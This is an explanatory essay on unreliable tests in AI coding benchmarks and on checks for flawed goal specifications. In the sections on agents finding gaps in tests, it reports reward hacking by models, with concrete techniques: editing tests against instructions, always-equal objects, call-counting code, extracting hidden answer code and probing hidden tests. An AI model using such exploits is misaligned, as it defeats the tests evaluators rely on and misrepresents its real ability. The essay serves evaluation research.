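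A model can pass a test that requires unstated details if it already knows them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and the model connected the parameter with a particular release of the software. A high score on such problems may therefore mean that the model saw the answers in training.

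METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found far fewer false rejections. It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 problems, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a wrongly rejected patch in only one of them. OpenAI, however, checked whether a correct patch could fail, while METR checked whether the patches that failed were correct. These checks can give different results because a patch can be wrong even if its test is unfair. The sample is also small, and METR did not select for problems that a strong model kept failing.

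### A second benchmark with the same faults

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

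Both reviews covered only tasks the filter had flagged, so they could not find faults it had missed. OpenAI ran the whole audit, which included no outside check of its labels.

Others have audited the same benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of 100 random tasks with help from the AI model Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked what the task asked for. One task's test had the answer reversed. An operator was supposed to return "true" when a value is not in a list, but the test expected "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so only incorrect programs could pass. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, though Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark.

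In OpenAI's audit, engineers considered the tests too weak in 9.4% of all tasks, while the reviewing agents considered them too weak in 4.1%. People who look for faults mainly among failed attempts will tend to miss weak tests, because these produce successes that nobody has a reason to question.

### Tests that accept patches the user would refuse

To look for false acceptances, METR showed maintainers AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, without being told who had written them, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR used that rate as the baseline instead of 100%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

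Some of these patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written. Whether a working but untidy patch counts as a false acceptance depends on what the user wants. A maintainer has to work with the code for years and cares about its style, which the tests do not check, much as the goal "cup on the table" does not cover the vase. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and unlike human developers, the models could not revise their work after a review.

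### Agents that find the gap in a test

The number of false acceptances also depends on how hard the agent looks for them. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its *50% time horizon*. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

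| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they are based on the same attempts. METR considers none of them robust. Even the lowest depends on METR catching the cheating, because an exploit that nobody noticed still counts as a success.

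In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this behaviour without having to detect it. They changed the tests of existing problems to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected the answer 2 might now expect 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required two different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test. A solution that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass is an exploit. They confirmed this for the problems taken from SWE-bench by checking that the original human patch and an empty patch both failed the altered tests.

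GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off problems and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter programming puzzles with one-off changes. Some models edited the tests, against their instructions. Others wrote an object that compared as equal to anything, or code that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the strictest wording replaced a looser one. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, it fell from 54% to 9% when the model could end the attempt by asking for human help. These problems were designed to be impossible, so the rates don't measure how often the models cheat when an honest solution exists.

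In a newer study of ordinary problems, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Jain's company, Cursor, used an AI agent to classify the attempts. A copied fix can be correct, in which case the end state belongs to the goal set. Someone who just wants working software may not mind, but a benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can solve the problem. The fault is that the test examines only the end state, while the intended goal also restricts how the agent gets there.

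### Inspecting sample members

The simplest check before an agent runs is to look at some states that the test accepts. If the goal consists of logical rules, the solver that generates candidates for the agent can also generate examples for the user.

Suppose someone learning to solve a Rubik's cube asks for a white cross. The rule from the earlier section requires four edge pieces to show white on the white face. The learner also needs each piece's second colour to match the centre of the neighbouring face. Only one of the 24 ways to arrange the four pieces matches all four centres, so a learner who looks at one randomly chosen member of the set has a 23 in 24 chance of seeing the fault.

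The sample has to consist of complete states. The solver's candidate for a white cross specifies only four white stickers, all of them correct, so checking those four would not reveal a problem elsewhere on the cube. The sample also has to be deliberately varied, because a solver returns solutions in the order its search finds them, and the first 20 may be nearly identical.

A user can also ask a solver for a state that meets both the goal and an added condition, such as "the vase is broken." If such a state exists, the solver shows it. If the solver proves that none exists, the result covers every state the rules describe, which no sample could do. But the user has to think of the vase first, and the rules have to represent it. Objects left out of the rules, such as a lamp, will not appear in any example.

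The user can't find false rejections by looking at accepted states. To find them, the user has to see states that fail the test. Random failures would be useless, since nearly all cube states lack a white cross. Near misses are more informative. For the test "cup at place 2 or 3", the solver could show a state with the cup at place 4, and the user would notice that this state is acceptable.

### Searching for members the user would refuse

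Random examples mostly reveal common faults. To find rarer ones, someone can search for bad states that pass. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did this for SWE-bench Verified:

1. A language model writes additional tests for each problem, with particular attention to code that the original patch affects but no test has exercised.
2. A language model takes the correct patch and makes variants of it, aiming for subtle faults that the original tests miss.
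3. Three language models vote on whether each variant is relevant to the problem and whether it behaves like the correct patch.
4. If a wrong variant passes, a model writes a new test that rejects it. If a correct variant fails, a model loosens the test responsible.

They then applied the new tests to 11,041 patches by leading AI agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The table compares the results with those of UTBoost, an earlier method that also used language models to add tests.

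| Tests | Patches rejected | Problems with a newly rejected patch |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 (1.0%) | 10 of 500 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 problems with overly strict tests | 1,683 (15.2%) | 206 of 500 |
| SWE-ABS, after repairing those tests | 2,184 (19.8%) | 251 of 500 |

The highest-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

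Anyone relying on UTBoost would have concluded that 99% of the passing patches were sound. A patch may still be faulty when a search finds no fault in it, and a better search may find 20 times as many faults across the same patches.

The stricter tests could also reject valid solutions. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems, they found 53 in which the new tests demanded details of the original patch. Step 4 was supposed to prevent this, but people still had to repair these tests. The method is also limited for the goals discussed here because it starts from a known correct patch, and nobody has a correct answer to modify for a timetable or a forgotten combination.

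### Holding back a second test

Another check is to write two tests and let the agent see only one. If an outcome passes the visible test but fails the hidden one, at least one of the tests is wrong. In the rubric experiments, stronger judges that were not used in training similarly exposed faults in the training judge.

Hiding tests also makes them harder to exploit. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero. The models' honest performance on the original problems fell too, since developers normally use tests to find their own mistakes. Read-only access to the tests restored honest performance, but the models could still write code that recognised a particular test.

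However, a hidden test is no better than its author's idea of the goal. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, but Yu and colleagues still counted about a fifth of the passing patches as wrong. Suppose two tests each accept 20% of bad outcomes and reject 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, requiring an outcome to pass both lets through only 4% of bad outcomes but rejects 19% of good ones. If the same person wrote both tests and forgot to check the vase in either, the second test removes none of the outcomes with a broken vase.

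An agent can also find out what a hidden test contains. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. A hidden test also stops being an independent check if the designer keeps revising the first test until the outcomes that pass it also pass the hidden one.

### Why no finite sample proves the set correct

If a user inspects 300 randomly chosen members of a goal set and all are good, the user can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the members are bad. If 1% were bad, a sample of 300 would contain no bad members about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A large set could still contain many bad members, however. For example, 1% of the cube states with a white cross is about 55 trillion states.

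A sample from the set measures how common bad members are, but the danger depends on whether the agent will choose one. Even a rare bad member can matter a lot if the agent looks for the easiest success instead of picking its end state at random. If one member in a million has a broken vase and happens to be the nearest, the agent will go there every time it starts from the same position.

Inspecting examples also cannot settle which set the user intends. As with examples of success, more than one goal set fits the user's judgements as long as any states remain unjudged. Rules and concepts make it reasonable to guess about those states, but the guess may be wrong. Even inspecting every state assumes that the user judges consistently, which may not hold. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously accepted.

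A more modest check is to show the user the plan before the agent acts. DeepCubeAg, for example, finds the final state before anyone touches the cube. The user can refuse that state, and other bad states in the set do no harm on that occasion. This works only if the program predicts the outcome correctly, and it doesn't reveal good states that the written set leaves out.
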